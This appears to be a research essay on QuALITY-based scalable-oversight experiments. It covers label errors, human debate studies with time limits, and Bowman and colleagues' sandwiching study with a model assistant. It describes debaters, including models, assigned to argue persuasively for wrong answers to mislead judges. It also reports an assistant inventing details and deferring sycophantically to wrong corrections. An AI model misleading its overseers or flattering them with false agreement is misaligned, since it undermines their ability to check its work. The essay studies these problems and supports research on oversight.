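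The readers' improvement also affected which questions were labelled HARD. If every question had been equally difficult, about 69 per cent would have been labelled HARD with readers as accurate as those in the first round, and about 35 per cent with readers as accurate as those in the last. Real questions vary in difficulty, but one labelled HARD early on might well have been labelled EASY later. Pang and colleagues' published data files give each question's round and all five hurried answers, so an experimenter could account for this when choosing questions.

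HARD also over-represents fiction. Hurried readers mostly failed on 54.7 per cent of the questions about Gutenberg stories, compared with 40.0 per cent for *Slate* and 26.2 per cent for the other nonfiction. As a result, about 82 per cent of HARD questions are about stories, and an experimenter who uses only HARD is mostly studying how people judge claims about old science fiction. Plot twists may partly explain why stories produced more hard questions. When Pang and colleagues tried to add transcripts of telephone conversations, their writers struggled to think of difficult questions because the conversations were short and mostly about everyday matters.

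### Untimed labels as the truth

Experimenters who use QuALITY score their judges against its answer key, so errors in the key affect their results. Pang and colleagues define the correct answer as the majority choice among the writer and the three or five unhurried readers. More than half of the readers must agree with it, and more than half must consider the question answerable and unambiguous. With only three readers, an answer can therefore stand even if one disagreed.

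The label differs from the writer's own answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions (3.6 per cent), because readers overruled the writer. This happened even though the writers had read the text, composed the questions and stood to lose a bonus if readers disagreed with them. Some of these cases are probably mistakes by the writer, but the vote cannot show who was right.

Agreement among the unhurried readers was high, with a median alpha of 0.71 per text. If the four options are about equally common, this means two readers of the same text gave different answers to about 22 per cent of the questions.

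Several of the rules tended to raise agreement. Pang and colleagues removed 11 readers for low accuracy, measured against the majority's answers, and replaced their work from that round. If a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40 per cent of the questions about a text, the researchers usually had someone else redo the task, assuming the reader had misunderstood something important. Readers also earned more when they agreed with the majority. These rules are reasonable protections against carelessness, but they would also penalise a careful reader who noticed something the others missed.

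Unhurried readers seem to share some of their mistakes. If three readers were each right 91.2 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority answer would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The majority answer of the three new readers matched the label only 93.5 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough, since the 91.2 per cent comes from other readers, whose own answers influenced the label. But one would expect such a shortfall if some questions mislead most people, or if some of the labels are wrong.

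Questions with wrong labels are more likely to end up in HARD, because a hurried reader who finds the true answer is counted as having missed the question. If 3 per cent of all labels were wrong and all of those questions were HARD, about 6 per cent of the HARD labels would be wrong. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) raises a similar worry about earlier reading tests. It examined 720 questions from the easy and hard parts of several datasets, partly to learn whether the supposedly hard ones were unsolvable. QuALITY used unhurried readers to remove such questions, and they seem to have removed most of them. Individual readers rated HARD questions as answerable and unambiguous 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for EASY ones.

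### How label errors limit a judge's score

If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a judge who always gives the true answer will score only 95 per cent. Label errors also change the scores of judges who make mistakes. Suppose the judge chooses between two options, as in most debates, and let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the errors in the labels, then

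measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term covers cases where the judge and the label are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong, so the judge gets undeserved credit.

The table shows the effect on three judges. The last two rows assume that every disagreement between the new readers and the labels came from a wrong label, which gives label error rates of 6.5 per cent overall and 10.9 per cent on HARD.

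| Share of labels that are wrong | Measured score of a perfect judge | Measured score of a judge who is right 80% of the time | Measured score of a judge who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 3% | 97.0% | 78.2% | 59.4% |
| 6.5% | 93.5% | 76.1% | 58.7% |
| 10.9% | 89.1% | 73.5% | 57.8% |

Errors in the answer key have a fairly small effect on comparisons between groups of judges. Even in the last row, a true difference of 20 points between two groups still shows up as nearly 16. It is much harder to tell how close a good judge is to perfect. A judge who scores 89 per cent on HARD questions may be wrong about one time in nine, or may be right every time and lose points only because the key is wrong.

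The share of wrong labels is unknown. Judging by the published percentages, the new readers disagreed with the labels on about 24 of 367 questions, some 18 of them HARD. In some of these cases the new readers were presumably wrong, which would make the share of wrong labels lower than the rate of disagreement. But new readers can also repeat the earlier readers' mistake, so that a wrong label looks correct. The sample is also small, with about 165 HARD questions, so the margin of error around 89.1 per cent is roughly five points either way.

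The formula also assumes that judges' errors are independent of errors in the labels. But a hurried judge might choose the same tempting wrong option that misled the unhurried majority, and that answer would be marked correct. A judge or model that scores higher than the label errors should allow must be matching some of the wrong labels. Any further gain in score may come from predicting the readers' votes better rather than understanding the text better.

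### When more time does not lead to the truth

Anyone who treats these labels as the truth assumes that people similar to the judges would answer correctly if they had more time. This assumption is reasonable for many questions in QuALITY. One asks how many caves two characters had travelled through before their crash. A careful reader can find the number in the story and show the passage to anyone who doubts it.

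The assumption is weaker when a question asks for an interpretation. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 questions by the kind of reasoning they require, and judged that 139 depend on symbolism or on an interpretation that goes beyond the text. Examples include questions about a story's tone and about the point a writer is making by comparing the film *Fight Club* to the UFC, a martial-arts competition. The 139 questions include 76 of the 251 HARD questions and 63 of the 249 EASY ones. These counts are approximate because the researchers sorted the questions without having read the full texts.

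An hour with the text helps with such questions, because a reader who has missed half the story will misjudge its tone. But beyond a certain point, an answer counts as correct largely because most careful readers prefer it. The people who wrote the questions were mainly educated Americans, and readers from elsewhere might settle on a different answer. If a judge in a debate rejects the answer labeled correct, the debate may have misled the judge or persuaded them of a defensible reading that most readers did not choose.

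Dropping questions also makes the assumption look safer than it is. Pang and colleagues discarded 883 questions, 11.6 per cent of the total, because the unhurried readers did not agree on an answer or most of them found the question unclear. A reading test has to drop such questions because they have no clear correct answer to score against. But this leaves only the questions on which more time led to agreement, while someone who supervises an AI system also has to deal with decisions on which careful people disagree.

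If work were beyond every expert, a vote could still produce a label, but the experts might all agree on a wrong one because they missed the same error, however long they looked. More time works in QuALITY because the answer is in the text and the readers can understand every sentence. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, relies on specialists' knowledge instead of extra time, but its answers are also limited to what specialists can establish.

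### Models that read as well as the labellers

When QuALITY appeared, the best model scored 55.4 per cent. The top score on the *QuALITY* leaderboard, which NYU's language research group (MLL) last updated in September 2024, is 83.1 per cent overall and 77.3 per cent on HARD. That system used OpenAI's GPT-4o with RAPTOR, a method for finding the relevant parts of a long text. Giving GPT-4o the whole text seems to work better. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got about 91 per cent of the development questions right this way, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini got about 81 per cent.

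These scores and the human score of 93.5 per cent all come from different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. But models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the best models of 2026 probably read these texts about as well as the people who made the labels, or better.

Some of this performance may come from memory. The texts are public, and Pang and colleagues withhold only the answers to the test questions, not those to the training and development questions. A developer who collects training data from the web could have picked up all of the public material unintentionally. Some researchers also train models on the texts deliberately. *SPA* (2026) generated new training material from 265 of the QuALITY texts to test how well a model could absorb their contents.

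Asking the questions without the text gives some indirect evidence. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that GPT-4 got 51.3 per cent right without the article and 86.1 per cent with it, while the older GPT-3.5 got 44.8 and 72.6 per cent. GPT-4 did slightly better without the article than hurried people had done with it. The sample question in the instructions for a similar test in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) gives the title and author of the work, so a model that remembered the text might be able to use it.

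But a model can also score well above 25 per cent by picking the most plausible-sounding option, as DeBERTaV3-large did in 2021. A score of 51.3 per cent could reflect some memory of the texts, better guessing, or both. A researcher could separate the two by writing new questions in the same style about stories published after the model's training ended, then checking whether its score without the text fell.

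How much this matters depends on the model's role in the experiment. If the model assists a human judge, it is supposed to have the text, so having memorized it does little harm. Memorized answers are worse, because the model might give the correct option without being able to find the passage that supports it, leaving the judge with nothing to check. If the model is the judge and is not supposed to see the text, any memory of the story gives it information the experimenter meant to withhold.

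High scores are a more serious problem for sandwiching, because the best models may no longer fall between the hurried and unhurried readers. They still did in 2022. NYU MLL added a result from that November for an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, which got 66.9 per cent of the development questions right, compared with 48.2 per cent for hurried readers and 93.5 per cent for unhurried ones.

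With an assistant that scores 91 per cent, a judge who accepts every answer also scores 91 per cent. A better way of working with the assistant could raise this by only two or three points before reaching the unhurried readers' score. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 91 to 93.5 per cent at the usual significance level, an experimenter would need about 1,800 independent judgements in each group. About 180 would be enough to detect a rise from 67 to 80 per cent. When a model this accurate disagrees with the label, the model may also be right.

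Experimenters can still use a weaker assistant. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces several datasets of flawed reasoning, argues that its datasets remain useful even after the best models master them, because researchers can still test whether a protocol helps weak judges evaluate models that have not. The paper considers unmastered datasets more useful, however, because protocols that work on them may be more likely to work with future systems.

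Another option is to assign the model a wrong answer and have it argue for that answer as well as it can, as in debate and consultancy. The model's own score on the test then matters much less, because the experimenter needs the label only to know which side was right. A model that understands the whole story may even be better at misleading someone who has read a fraction of it.

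## Debates judged against the clock

Soon after building QuALITY, researchers at New York University used it to test whether debate helps hurried judges. They ran two experiments in 2022, with people rather than language models writing the arguments. In both, the judges did no better with the arguments than without them.

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) explains that Samuel Bowman, who led the group, wanted to run sandwiching experiments in which reading time took the place of expertise. The group began with human writers because language models still handled long texts badly. If skilled writers with a financial incentive to persuade could not help a judge, there was less reason to expect much from a model.

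### Two arguments and 90 seconds

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A wrong option qualified if at least three of QuALITY's five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the unhurried readers had called it the most tempting. They dropped questions with no such option.

Fourteen freelance writers then read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one of the two options in at most 500 characters and supported it with one to three short quotations, called snippets. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The group released 2,944 of these arguments, covering 112 stories.

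The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which revealed the story. When the time ran out the story disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to choose. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. Each worker rotated through three conditions, never seeing the same question twice:

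- In the passage condition, the worker saw only the story.
- In the snippet condition, the worker also saw the quotations for both options. Clicking on one scrolled to its place in the story and highlighted it.
- In the argument condition, the worker saw the story, the quotations and the two written arguments.

Parrish and colleagues report the percentages only in an appendix, where they divide the questions by how the wrong option had qualified:

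| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Correct with the story only | Correct with snippets | Correct with snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the top row, so accuracy over all questions must have been roughly 65 to 69 per cent with the story alone, 73 per cent with snippets, and 70 or 71 per cent with snippets and arguments. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The conditions rank in the same order in the paper's main chart, which shows how many of the three workers got each question right.

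The snippets helped even though writers had picked about half of them to support a wrong answer. This fits the theory of debate, since a worker with snippets could start reading at a relevant paragraph instead of searching for one. The written arguments were meant to explain why the snippets mattered, but accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower with them in every row of the table. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

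Judges in later work also relied on quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 study of debates between language models, 81 per cent of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they based their decisions mostly on the quotes.

The bottom row of the table shows that workers with only the story did worst on wrong options that had tempted unhurried readers but not hurried ones. Parrish and colleagues expected the reverse, because their passage condition was so close to the hurried test in QuALITY. They suggest that searching was much easier than in QuALITY because workers had more time and only two options, but this doesn't explain why the options that had fooled hurried readers were now the easiest to reject. An option that still tempts someone who knows the whole story may be harder to rule out. Whatever the reason, the mistakes people made under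 one time limit poorly predicted the mistakes they made under another.

### Rebuttals and five minutes

Each argument in the single-turn study supported one option without answering the argument for the other. In one question, the judge had to choose what showed that a retired space pilot named Si was humble. The argument for the correct option is that he does not expect anyone in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The argument for the other is that he has modest wants and does not care about the gold watch he received at a banquet. Both are plausible, and neither gives the judge a reason to reject the other.

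Bowman commented that single-turn debate seemed to need "an extremely careful judge", which the group did not quite have because of the time limit. He expected a longer exchange to be more forgiving. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New freelance writers each wrote a counter-argument to an argument from the earlier dataset and could include further snippets.

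One question in this study asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct option is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong option is that bounty hunters must be involved because the masters want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal is that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the masters want to study the passengers. A judge with the text could check both of these claims quickly.

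The researchers also replaced the crowdworkers with more carefully selected judges and used a pilot to decide how much time to give them. They hired 32 freelancers, who judged each question three times:

1. They read the opening snippets, with or without the arguments, and gave a verdict. They had no time limit and could not see the story.
2. They read the second round of material and judged again, still without a time limit.
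3. They saw the story for up to five minutes and gave a final verdict.

Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 judges who did best on the final verdict. These judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first verdict, 56 over the second and 117 over the third. To leave enough time for harder questions, the researchers based the time limit on the slower judgements rather than the median. A quarter of the first verdicts had taken more than 101 seconds, and a quarter of the third more than 195. These add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set the limit at five minutes per judgement.

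In the main experiment, the judges had the story and the snippets from the start, and in half the conditions they had the arguments too. They judged once after the opening round and again after the rebuttals, with five minutes each time. The comparison group also judged twice but saw only the snippets from each round. No judges saw the story alone, because the earlier study had shown that snippets help.

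Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with confident verdicts at the ends and abstention in the middle. Under the "simple" incentives, a fully confident verdict earned 60 cents if it was right and cost 60 cents if it was wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Abstaining therefore paid better on average unless a judge was at least 60 per cent sure. The judges were more confident than expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. After two rounds the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better for any judge less than 75 per cent sure, and told the judges that abstaining was much better than being wrong.

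The table gives the results. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correct verdicts when abstentions are left out.

| Incentives and judgement | Help | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when judges answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Simple, first | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple, second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
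| Simple, second | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Abstention encouraged, first | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Abstention encouraged, first | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Abstention encouraged, second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Abstention encouraged, second | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

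On the first judgement under simple incentives, judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments and 72.8 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Leaving out abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second judgement, the incentives or any combination of the three. However, the degrees of freedom they report for a related analysis imply that it used data from only 13 judges, so the test could easily have missed a difference of two or three points in either direction.

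The rebuttals made almost no difference under simple incentives. When the payments encouraged abstention, the share of correct answers among judges who read the rebuttals rose by 4.1 points between the first and second judgements. But it rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw only the new snippets, so most of the gain probably came from the extra quotations or the extra five minutes. In both groups the share of wrong answers stayed the same, and the additional correct answers came from fewer abstentions.

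Under simple incentives, judges who were given arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who weren't. This difference mostly disappeared when the payments encouraged abstention. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake. But the judges had already had two rounds of practice when the payments changed, so practice may also have reduced the difference.

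### Why the arguments did not help

Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Four of the researchers read four randomly chosen stories and rated the arguments about them from 1 to 10, asking whether the writer could have made a better case. The average ratings were between 7.1 and 7.9, slightly higher for arguments supporting correct answers. They also found that 90 per cent of the rebuttals for the correct side, and 85 per cent of those for the wrong side, answered the opposing argument.

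The two-turn study was therefore a fair test of whether the earlier arguments had failed because they were independent of each other. Adding a reply did not help, but a debate with one reply is still short. Michael and colleagues point out that the writers never had to defend their rebuttals, so they had less reason to avoid claims an opponent could expose. The judges also could not ask questions. Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, replied to Bowman's post that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle the questions under debate, though they might have to become quite complicated.

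Some of the questions may also be unsuitable for debate. The raters noticed that debaters defending a false claim about a fact in the story were at a strong disadvantage. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides were more evenly matched, and sometimes both answers were defensible. Beth Barnes described a related difficulty in a comment on Bowman's post. In her own debates about short stories, she wrote, debaters often could not say why they believed a text implied something, because they had picked it up from many small details of style and wording. Such debaters can't point a judge to their evidence, however much time the judge has.

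Mistrust is another possible explanation. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey after the single-turn study, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. Another 51 said they had used them, and 19 gave unclear answers. Ignoring the arguments is sensible when half are written to mislead, but it also means that nearly a quarter of these workers had given up on the protocol. Mistrust can't easily account for the whole result, because workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Workers who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. However, the workers chose their own strategies, so poor searchers may have relied more on the arguments, which would hide some of the arguments' benefit. The two-turn study did not test mistrust separately.

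Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn more by skimming the story. The single-turn data give this some indirect support. Workers who did well with the story alone also tended to do well when they had arguments, with a correlation of 0.43, so skill at searching probably still mattered in the argument condition. Neither study could test the idea, because every judge in the main experiments had the story. The researchers may have made the problem worse in the two-turn study by selecting the judges who performed best after seeing the text.

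The remaining explanation is that reading the arguments took too much of the judges' time. At an ordinary reading speed for these stories, two 500-character arguments take about half a minute to a minute. With three snippets of the maximum length on each side, reading everything could take more than the 90 seconds allowed. Parrish and colleagues had already raised the limit from 60 seconds because early judges complained about this. They later doubted that reading time was the main problem, because pilot judges with up to 120 seconds did hardly any better, and the median worker in the main study finished well within the limit.

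But workers who finished early may still have skimmed. The median worker took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without, so few can have read the arguments carefully and also checked the story as thoroughly as without them. Workers also seem to have been influenced by how much an argument contained. They were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an argument's answer for every ten extra words, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra snippet. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length was no guide to which answer was right.

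The two-turn study gave judges more time, with a limit of five minutes. In its pilot, the median judge needed 73 seconds for the opening material, about a quarter of that limit. The arguments still did not help. This is some evidence against the reading-time explanation, but the study also used different judges and payments. The longer limit also gave judges without arguments more time to search the story, which made it harder for the arguments to show a benefit.

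### The help has to fit inside the limit too

A time limit restricts judges' use of the arguments as well as their own checking of the story, so the same limit does not quite handicap judges with and without arguments equally. If a judge with 90 seconds spends 40 reading arguments, only 50 are left for the story, while a judge without arguments has all 90. The experiment then measures what the arguments add, minus what the judge would have found in the story during those 40 seconds.

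If the arguments raised accuracy by five points but reading them left judges 40 fewer seconds with the story, which lowered accuracy by five, the experimenter would see no difference, just as if the arguments were worthless and every judge ignored them. Snippets are less affected because they are quick to read and save the judge from searching, which may partly explain why they helped when the arguments did not.

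A null result under a time limit can therefore mean that debate is weak or that the judges had too little time to use it. Bowman called the single-turn result "a very slight update" towards thinking debate difficult to use in practice. After the two-turn study, he wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task or with such limits on time and discussion. Later studies found gains under other conditions. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who were right more often with debate than with consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate raised non-experts' accuracy on scientific and technological topics from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

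An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by timing the arguments separately from the story. In the pilot for the two-turn study, judges read the debate without a time limit and then had five minutes with the story. The main experiment instead put reading and searching under the same limit. If it had kept the pilot's arrangement and compared judges with and without arguments, reading the arguments would not have taken time away from searching.

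Whether the time a judge spends reading a debate should count against the time limit depends on what the limit is supposed to represent. An overseer who has five minutes to approve a piece of work loses checking time by reading a debate about it, so an experiment that models this situation should count the reading time. But if the limit stands in for a lack of ability, the lost time is a side effect of the method. An overseer who doesn't know enough chemistry to check a claim may need time to read an argument about it, but reading it doesn't reduce their knowledge of chemistry.

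## Timed judges with an AI assistant

A written debate takes up a hurried judge's time even when the judge doesn't need to read all of it. An assistant that answers questions may take less time, because the judge decides what to ask and when to stop. Bowman and colleagues gave judges such an assistant in 2022, in the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Judges did much better with it, both on exam questions that required knowledge they lacked and on questions about stories they had no time to read.

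### One experiment with two kinds of gap

The exam questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects at high-school, undergraduate and professional level. Judges had no time limit on these questions, but they could not look anything up when working alone. The stories came from QuALITY, and judges had five minutes per question. The gap on QuALITY was mostly quantitative, since most judges would have found the answer with more time to read the story. On MMLU it was mostly qualitative, because a judge who didn't know what a negative covenant is in property law could not work it out by thinking longer.

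Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The published results leave out one person from each group of five.

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained with RLHF to be helpful. A session on QuALITY went as follows:

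1. The judge opened the task, which started the five-minute timer. The story was already in the chat window, where both the judge and the assistant could read it.
2. The judge read the question and its four options. The assistant did not see these unless the judge typed them in.
3. The judge asked the assistant anything they liked, and could search the story to check its replies. A reset button erased the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it on the judge's screen.
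4. The judge chose an answer and one of five levels of confidence, from a pure guess to certainty. If the time ran out, the software submitted whatever the judge had selected.
5. The judge then saw the correct answer.

Bowman and colleagues revealed the answers so that judges could learn which strategies worked. They acknowledge that this removes a central difficulty of oversight, since real overseers would have to decide for themselves when a method had become reliable. But the judges do not seem to have learned much from the feedback. Their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

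The instructions also warned judges that the assistant would be right less than three quarters of the time if they just asked it for the answer. An overseer of a new system might not have even this rough an estimate of its accuracy.

### What the assistant added

The researchers tested the model alone in several ways. In the simplest, they gave it the question and took the option it rated most likely. In the most successful, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model picked the best attempt, and the first model used that attempt to answer. For groups of four judges, they calculated a weighted vote by multiplying the probabilities the judges had given each option, so someone who was only guessing had no influence.

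| Who answered | MMLU, no time limit | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Judges alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Judges with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Judges with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% (estimate) | 93.5% |

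On QuALITY, judges were right 28 percentage points more often with the assistant than without it, and ten points more often than the model at its best. They had five minutes in both conditions, so the gain is net of the time they spent typing questions and reading replies. In the debate studies, written arguments produced no clear gain under a time limit, but half of those arguments defended wrong answers. The assistant's help was easier to use because nobody had instructed it to mislead.

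The unaided judges scored surprisingly low on QuALITY. Pang and colleagues' hurried readers got 48.2 per cent right with 45 seconds, so five minutes seems to have brought almost no improvement. Some of this may be chance, since each figure for judges is based on only 100 questions. The conditions also differed: Pang and colleagues paid for correct answers and let readers study the question before the timer started, while Bowman and colleagues' judges worked through 100 stories with an assistant before working without one. Bowman and colleagues argue that any practice from this would have helped the unaided judges and so made the assistant look less useful. Practice would have that effect, but the judges may also have been tired or bored by then, or may never have learned to skim well because the assistant had done the searching. If so, the assistant's real contribution was smaller than 28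 points.

With the assistant, judges became more confident on both tasks, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely on QuALITY. There, average confidence rose from 38 to 75 per cent, and assisted judges got 77 per cent of answers right. On MMLU it rose from 54 to 80 per cent, about five points above their accuracy. Of the answers that reached the highest possible confidence in the weighted vote, 99 per cent, only 88 per cent were correct on QuALITY and 81 per cent on MMLU.

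### How much of each gap the assistant closed

One way to compare the two tasks is to ask how much of the distance between unaided judges and the reference score the assistant made up:

share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) / (reference score − unaided score).

With the weighted votes, this gives:

- (86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0), or about 83 per cent, for the time gap on QuALITY
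- (78.0 − 66.0) / (90.0 − 66.0), or 50 per cent, for the knowledge gap on MMLU

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that an assistant makes up for missing time better than for missing knowledge. That would make a time limit a seriously flawed stand-in, because a protocol would look more effective in the experiment than it would be for an overseer who lacked expertise.

The data are too thin to support this conclusion. With 100 questions in each condition, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is roughly 16 points either way for the QuALITY share and 39 points for the MMLU share. Only four people took part in each task, which adds uncertainty, and the two groups were different people.

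The comparison also depends on the use of votes. Using the judges' average scores instead, with the same reference scores, gives shares of about 63 per cent for QuALITY and 55 per cent for MMLU, which removes most of the difference. Voting matters because it mainly helped judges without the assistant on MMLU and judges with the assistant on QuALITY. On MMLU, it added nearly nine points without the assistant, presumably because one person knew some law and another some physics, but only 2.6 points with it. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without the assistant and 9.2 with it. Perhaps the MMLU judges accepted the same mistakes from the assistant, while the QuALITY judges caught different mistakes by looking at the story. Bowman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

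The reference scores also differ in how they were obtained. Pang and colleagues measured the 93.5 per cent with real readers, but the 90 per cent for MMLU is the MMLU researchers' guess at what a committee of experts would score. The assistant closed 63 per cent of the knowledge gap if experts would really score 85 per cent, and 41 per cent of it if they would score 95 per cent.

Finally, the tasks differed in more than whether judges lacked time or expertise. On QuALITY, the evidence was on the screen, so judges could check a claim in seconds. On MMLU, they had only the assistant's word and what they already knew. The MMLU judges might have done better if they could have searched a textbook, and the QuALITY judges might have done worse if they had spent their five minutes without access to the story. The model's relative strength also differed. At its best, it beat the unaided vote by 17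 points on QuALITY, but it was no better than the unaided vote on MMLU, so the MMLU judges as a group did not really fit the sandwiching design.

### The reader who did not need more time

The two people the researchers excluded had scored far above their colleagues without any help. One got 84 per cent right on MMLU, where the other four participants averaged 57, and the second got 89 per cent on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49. Both also beat the model's best score, so they did not fit a design that needed the model to be more capable than the participants. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two they thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

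Reading a 5,000-word story in five minutes requires reading 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the ordinary speed for these texts. Someone who can read that fast, or who skims exceptionally well, is barely affected by the time limit. The fast reader scored 4.5 points below the untimed reference, while the other four averaged about 45 points below it. The limit created a large oversight gap for four judges and almost none for the fifth, so time limits that constrain most judges may not constrain the best ones.

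The same thing can happen with a knowledge gap, as the excluded MMLU participant shows. But an experimenter who wants people without legal training can ask about their education beforehand. Reading speed is harder to find out, and it probably varies with the kind of text. An experimenter could time each person on similar stories and then set their limit at, say, a quarter of that time. Screening people before the experiment would also work, and would avoid removing them after their results were known.

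Excluding the fast reader afterwards lowered the unaided average on QuALITY from about 57 per cent to 49. If that reader scored 89 per cent with the assistant too, the average gain across all five people would have been about 23 points rather than 28. Bowman and colleagues concede that removing such people makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

### What judges did with five minutes

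Conversations averaged 6.3 turns on QuALITY and 10.9 on MMLU. Judges restarted the conversation twice per question on average on MMLU, but only about once in ten questions on QuALITY, even though the instructions recommended it.

Resets mattered because the assistant seldom contradicted itself. Once it had made a mistake, it tended to fit its later replies to that mistake. It also accepted judges' corrections too easily, even when the judge was wrong. To work around this, MMLU judges turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question and reset after each one to check whether the replies were consistent. They also asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the question as a whole. One judge wrote that this prevented them from being "primed into believing false answers". In a question about a restriction on building plots, for example, a judge first pasted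 in the case and asked what the restriction was an example of. After a reset, the judge asked what each legal term in the options meant. After a second reset, the judge gave the assistant the case and all four options.

QuALITY judges rarely used the true-or-false method, and Bowman and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the time limit. If so, the limit reduced reading time and also discouraged a slow but useful way of testing an unreliable source.

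Judges used their limited time to look for evidence in the story. One judge said the most reliable method was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and check it against the text. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that a judge could search for. The judges depended on the assistant to find passages, but they could decide for themselves whether a passage supported the answer. They found the assistant much less useful on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, where it was more likely to invent details or rely on weak evidence.

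One published conversation shows how this worked with a rather poor assistant. The question asked what a night in a pleasure palace had cost a space patrolman named Dennis, apart from money. The assistant said that it had distracted him from his duties and let a pirate escape, but the passage it quoted as support was mostly about a letter from a woman and a dancer. The judge then asked about details from the answer options, including whether Dennis had been mugged, had a girlfriend, or had gone into rehab. The assistant said he had been mugged but went on to describe a space battle. It added that he had lost his fiancée and had not gone into rehab. The judge pieced these replies together and chose the right option.

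On one MMLU question, a careful judge still chose the wrong answer. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The judge held three separate conversations with the assistant and presented two of the options as true-or-false statements. In the first conversation, the assistant described the experiment without mentioning how much work the groups had done. In the other two, it gave different accounts of which style had produced the most, but both times it wrongly ruled out authoritarian leadership. The judge chose democratic leadership. The judge might have taken the inconsistent details as a warning, but had nothing to check them against, and further conversations would probably have repeated the error.

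### Checking or deferring

A judge who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can do better than both the model and an unaided judge, without checking anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this explains part of the gain on MMLU. They reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' conversations together with a second set that the same researchers had collected.

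On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. Judges who answered correctly had written an average of 4.5 messages to the assistant, compared with 5.6 for judges who answered wrongly. The difference was larger in the second dataset, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Judges who had reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, length and accuracy were not significantly related. Judges averaged 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong, and in the second dataset they averaged 4.4 when right and 4.6 when wrong.

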